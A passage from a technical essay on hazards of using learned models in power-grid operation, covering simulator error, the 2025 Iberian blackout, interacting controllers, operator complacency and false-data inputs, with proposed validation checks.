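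The result is promising for slow drifts in a grid's behaviour, but it provides little evidence about events like Odessa. The disturbances were sudden changes in load, and the mismatch came from a few altered parameters. From the description, the "actual" grid does not appear to have contained plants that disconnected unexpectedly. Such disconnections would produce a jump rather than a slightly different oscillation.

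The networks also need the first second of measurements, or 100 samples, before they can predict the rest of the response. These are available when replaying a recorded disturbance, but not in N-1 analysis, where the disturbance hasn't happened. The team would need another way to start the correction.

A corrected simulator used as the reference contains a learned model that also needs validating. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend testing each updated correction on disturbances held back from training and comparing it with the uncorrected simulator before anyone uses it. They also found it difficult to adapt a network to a changed grid with only 50 new disturbances. Retraining one of the networks in their usual way failed to capture the new oscillation frequencies, so they had to change that network's design.

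There is a good case that existing protection limits the harm from simulator errors. Operators worked with imperfect simulators long before learned models existed. Relays and reserves respond to the real grid, not the simulated one, and neither Odessa nor the data-centre events caused a widespread blackout. Simulators are also improving. *PERC1 Data Center Modeling* (Kosterev, 2026) describes work with equipment manufacturers on a second generation of data-centre models.

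This reply shows that a learned model does not necessarily make the simulator's error worse, but the argument is weaker when the model is meant to run the grid closer to its limits. An engineer who distrusts the simulator might stop at 400 MW, where line 3 would carry 150 MW after the data centre disconnects. If she then uses the remaining 50 MW because she trusts a fast surrogate, she removes the margin that had been covering the simulator's error.

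### Rules that leave out the hazard

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. It was the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by a cascade of high voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides that accompany the panel's findings. None of the causes listed in the slides involves a learned model.

Transmission lines absorb more reactive power when they carry more current. If the transfer on the three-line grid falls from 450 to 250 MW with all three lines in service, the reactive power the lines absorb falls from about 81 to 25 megavars. Voltage then rises unless other equipment absorbs the difference. A check of line loadings would record this as an improvement, because every line now has more spare capacity.

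Something similar happened in Spain that morning, when Spanish and French operators took agreed measures against oscillations. These damped the oscillations but reduced the load on the lines, which raised voltage, though it stayed within the operating range. Generators then began to disconnect: Spain lost 355 MW in Granada at 12:32:57, 727 MW in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 MW across several provinces a second later. Each loss also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further and more generators tripped. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first of these losses, all AC lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

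The panel found gaps in nearly every layer that might have stopped this:

| Layer | Gap in Spain |
|---|---|
| Upper voltage limit | At 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, it left little room below the voltage at which generators disconnect |
| Renewable plants with a fixed power factor | Their reactive power followed their output and did not respond to voltage |
| Conventional generators | They had to follow a reactive-power reference at least 75% of the time, but no rule specified how they should respond to fast changes |
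| Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power | Staff switched them by hand; about 58% of the capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest |
| Automatic load shedding | It worked as a response to falling frequency but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage |

A test can therefore reproduce a clause exactly and still miss the hazard. Under the fixed-power-factor rule, a solar plant that absorbs 20 megavars at 100 MW must absorb 8 at 40 MW. A learned controller that follows this rule perfectly passes the test. But when the plant's output drops from 100 MW to 40 MW, the plant absorbs 12 megavars less just as the lines also absorb less, and both changes raise the voltage. A generator could also meet the 75% rule and fail to support the voltage during the one hour when the grid depends on it.

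The blackout involved non-compliant equipment as well as bad rules. ENTSO-E found that some conventional generators did not meet even the 75% rule, and that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Small solar installations may have added to the problem. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* reports that such installations are sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission grid's voltage is acceptable. A simulator that checks only transmission voltages would treat them as still connected.

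To look for such hazards, a team has to simulate what happens just beyond the limit. It can raise the voltage by a few kilovolts, apply the protection settings actually installed in each plant, and remove the reactive power of any generator that disconnects. It should measure the margin to the first disconnection as well as to the legal limit. For example, if plants disconnect at 440 kV, the gap above Spain's limit is only 5 kV, or 0.0125 per unit on a 400 kV base. The uncorrected simulator's typical voltage error in the 68-bus experiment was slightly larger than that.

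Some of the necessary evidence may not exist. Phasor measurement units record voltage and current many times a second with precise time stamps, but Digital Substation reports that Spain and Portugal had too few of them for investigators to reconstruct the oscillations fully. Engineers can therefore only partly check a simulation of those minutes.

ENTSO-E (2026) calls the remedies "already technologically deployable". PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied directly to the causes, and says the Spanish government has already taken several measures. The outer layer of protection also worked, and the rest of the European grid was undisturbed apart from a brief interruption in a small part of southern France.

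That is strong evidence that separating a failing region can protect its neighbours. It is less reassuring about protection inside the region, where load shedding was a sound defence against a different kind of emergency. Better voltage control should make a repeat less likely, but the missing tests were added to the rules only after the event showed they were needed. A learned model tested only against the old rules would have gone without those tests too.

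### Sound components that interact badly

A connection test usually studies one controller and treats the rest of the grid as fixed or passive. Suppose three batteries at the same node each measure the voltage once a second and correct 80% of any deviation. One battery alone leaves 20% of the deviation each second, so the voltage settles quickly. Two correct 160%, so the voltage overshoots, but it still settles because each new deviation is only 60% as large as the last, in the opposite direction. Three correct 240%, so a deviation of 1% grows to −1.4%, then +2.0%, then −2.7%.

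Three batteries can interact badly even when each battery and every pair has passed its test. Learned controllers make this harder to foresee because their response can change with the operating point. For example, three neural networks might interact safely at midday but badly at night.

There seems to be no documented case of learned controllers causing such oscillations on a real transmission grid, but events involving conventional equipment show that the risk is real. ERCOT lists an oscillation event at data centres in Dominion's territory in the eastern US, and ENTSO-E names complex interactions between active participants as one of the main lessons of the Iberian blackout.

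Components can also interact without exchanging any signal if they react to the same event. On the same slides, ERCOT lists two events of about 1,500 MW each in which multiple data centres in Dominion's territory tripped. According to a Utility Dive article, a data centre can meet all its connection obligations and still pose a poorly modelled risk of this kind. The contingency list might include the loss of each site separately but omit the real contingency, which is the loss of all of them together.

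A shared forecast could have the same effect. Suppose 50 companies each forecast demand with a typical error of 10 MW. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the total is about 71 MW (10 × √50), because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If all 50 buy the same forecast, the errors don't cancel and the typical error of the total is 500 MW. Each company's forecast is equally accurate in both cases, so validating the forecasts one by one would not reveal the difference.

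The companies may also act at the same moment. Fifty batteries of 20 MW that follow the same forecast could all start charging at 14:00, adding 1,000 MW of demand almost at once. ENTSO-E found that some Spanish solar and wind plants without ramp limits changed their output so quickly that the effect on the grid was comparable to switching equipment on or off. Its slides do not attribute those changes to learned forecasts.

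To find harmful interactions between controllers, the team has to run the real control code of neighbouring plants together in one detailed EMT simulation. Manufacturers often keep that code secret, so the grid operator may need to run the simulation itself under confidentiality agreements. For shared forecasts, a register of which companies use which supplier would be a good start. The operator can then compare the companies' errors hour by hour and simulate all users of one forecast acting together.

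Operators have defences against both problems. Ramp limits stop a fleet from changing its output too quickly, and relays can disconnect a plant that oscillates badly. Operators can also damp oscillations by changing power flows, as the Spanish and French operators did on the morning of the blackout. But their measures also brought the grid closer to a voltage problem, which shows a limit of relying on separate defences. Any test of a defensive measure should check all the operating limits, including those the measure is not meant to protect.

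### Engineers who stop checking

An engineer's ability to catch a model's mistakes can decline as the model improves. Suppose a surrogate misses one violation in 350, which on the three-line grid means about one miss a year. With six crews working in rotation, each would be on duty for a miss about once every six years. The engineers would get almost no practice at spotting misses, and each correct label would give them more reason to trust the next one.

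Published measurements of this effect in grid operators using learned models are hard to find. The best-known experiments come from aviation and used conventional automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked people to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people whose system's reliability stayed constant were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures well.

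The last result affects how a utility should measure c, the share of a model's misses that engineers catch. A training session that asks engineers only to look for false "safe" labels recreates the easy condition and will probably overestimate c. A realistic session should include phone calls, alarms and switching work, with only a few errors planted among many correct labels. The utility should repeat the session after staff have used the model for several months, because they do not yet trust the model when they first take part.

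Professional experience does not seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots used to computerised cockpits and found that they too missed events and followed wrong automatic cues. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt responsible checked the automation more and made fewer errors. So naming an engineer in the role statement may not be enough to make her check.

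A control room is likely to have a higher c than the cockpit in the experiments, because several trained people work together, regular contingency analysis continues in the background, and most decisions allow minutes rather than seconds. A utility still has to measure c, because the background analysis helps only if someone reads it, and several people who all trust the same label are not independent checks.

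In a fast event, even an attentive engineer may have no time to intervene. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* notes that there was very little time to stop the factors behind the blackout from getting worse. The 24 seconds between the first large loss and separation were too short for staff to connect the remaining reactors by hand. A manual override would also have been of little use against a learned controller acting in those seconds.

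### False inputs

The miss rates discussed so far apply only if the model receives true information about the grid. If false measurements hide one violation in every 100, the overall miss rate is at least 1 in 100, even if the model is perfect.

Suppose 470 MW is flowing to city B, but the control room receives a value of 440 MW. Using that value, the surrogate estimates that losing line 1 would put 147 MW on line 3 and labels the transfer safe. The true figure is 157 MW, which is above the line's rating. The run-time power flow does not catch the error, and neither does the reference simulator if the team later reviews the case, because both use the same incorrect value.

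The cause may be an ordinary fault, such as a failed sensor or an old value with a new time stamp, or it may be deliberate. Control centres already test for bad data, but *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that false measurements can pass the usual test if they are consistent with one another. That result did not involve a learned model.

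Learned models have their own weakness, in that a small change in the input can sometimes cause a large change in the output. *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (Chen, Tan and Deka, 2018) found that slightly altered data could mislead models that classify power-quality disturbances and models that forecast building demand. The tests used data sets rather than a working grid. In the GridAnchor experiment described earlier, learned agents controlled a simulated feeder, and the detector mostly missed data that were out of date but consistent.

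Here the operator needs a measurement that reaches the control room by another route, since a second model that reads the same data is of little use. In the example, meters at the power stations in region A might show 970 MW of generation against 500 MW of local demand, which leaves 470 MW for export and exposes the error. A neighbouring operator's readings at the other end of a line can also provide this check. Before approving the model, the team can also measure how sensitive it is near the limits, and reject it if an error within the sensors' normal accuracy turns an alarm into a "safe" label.

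Several existing safeguards may limit the danger from false inputs. Cybersecurity rules restrict access to control systems, and important quantities often have more than one sensor. Both measures make false inputs rarer, although compromised communication equipment shared by the sensors can defeat both at once. Protection relays measure the current on their own line without relying on the control room's data.

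Relays give the most dependable protection of the three, but they protect equipment rather than the supply to customers. If line 1 trips while the true transfer is 470 MW, the relays disconnect line 3 and then line 2, in the cascade described earlier. The city loses its imports even though every relay has worked correctly and no line is damaged.
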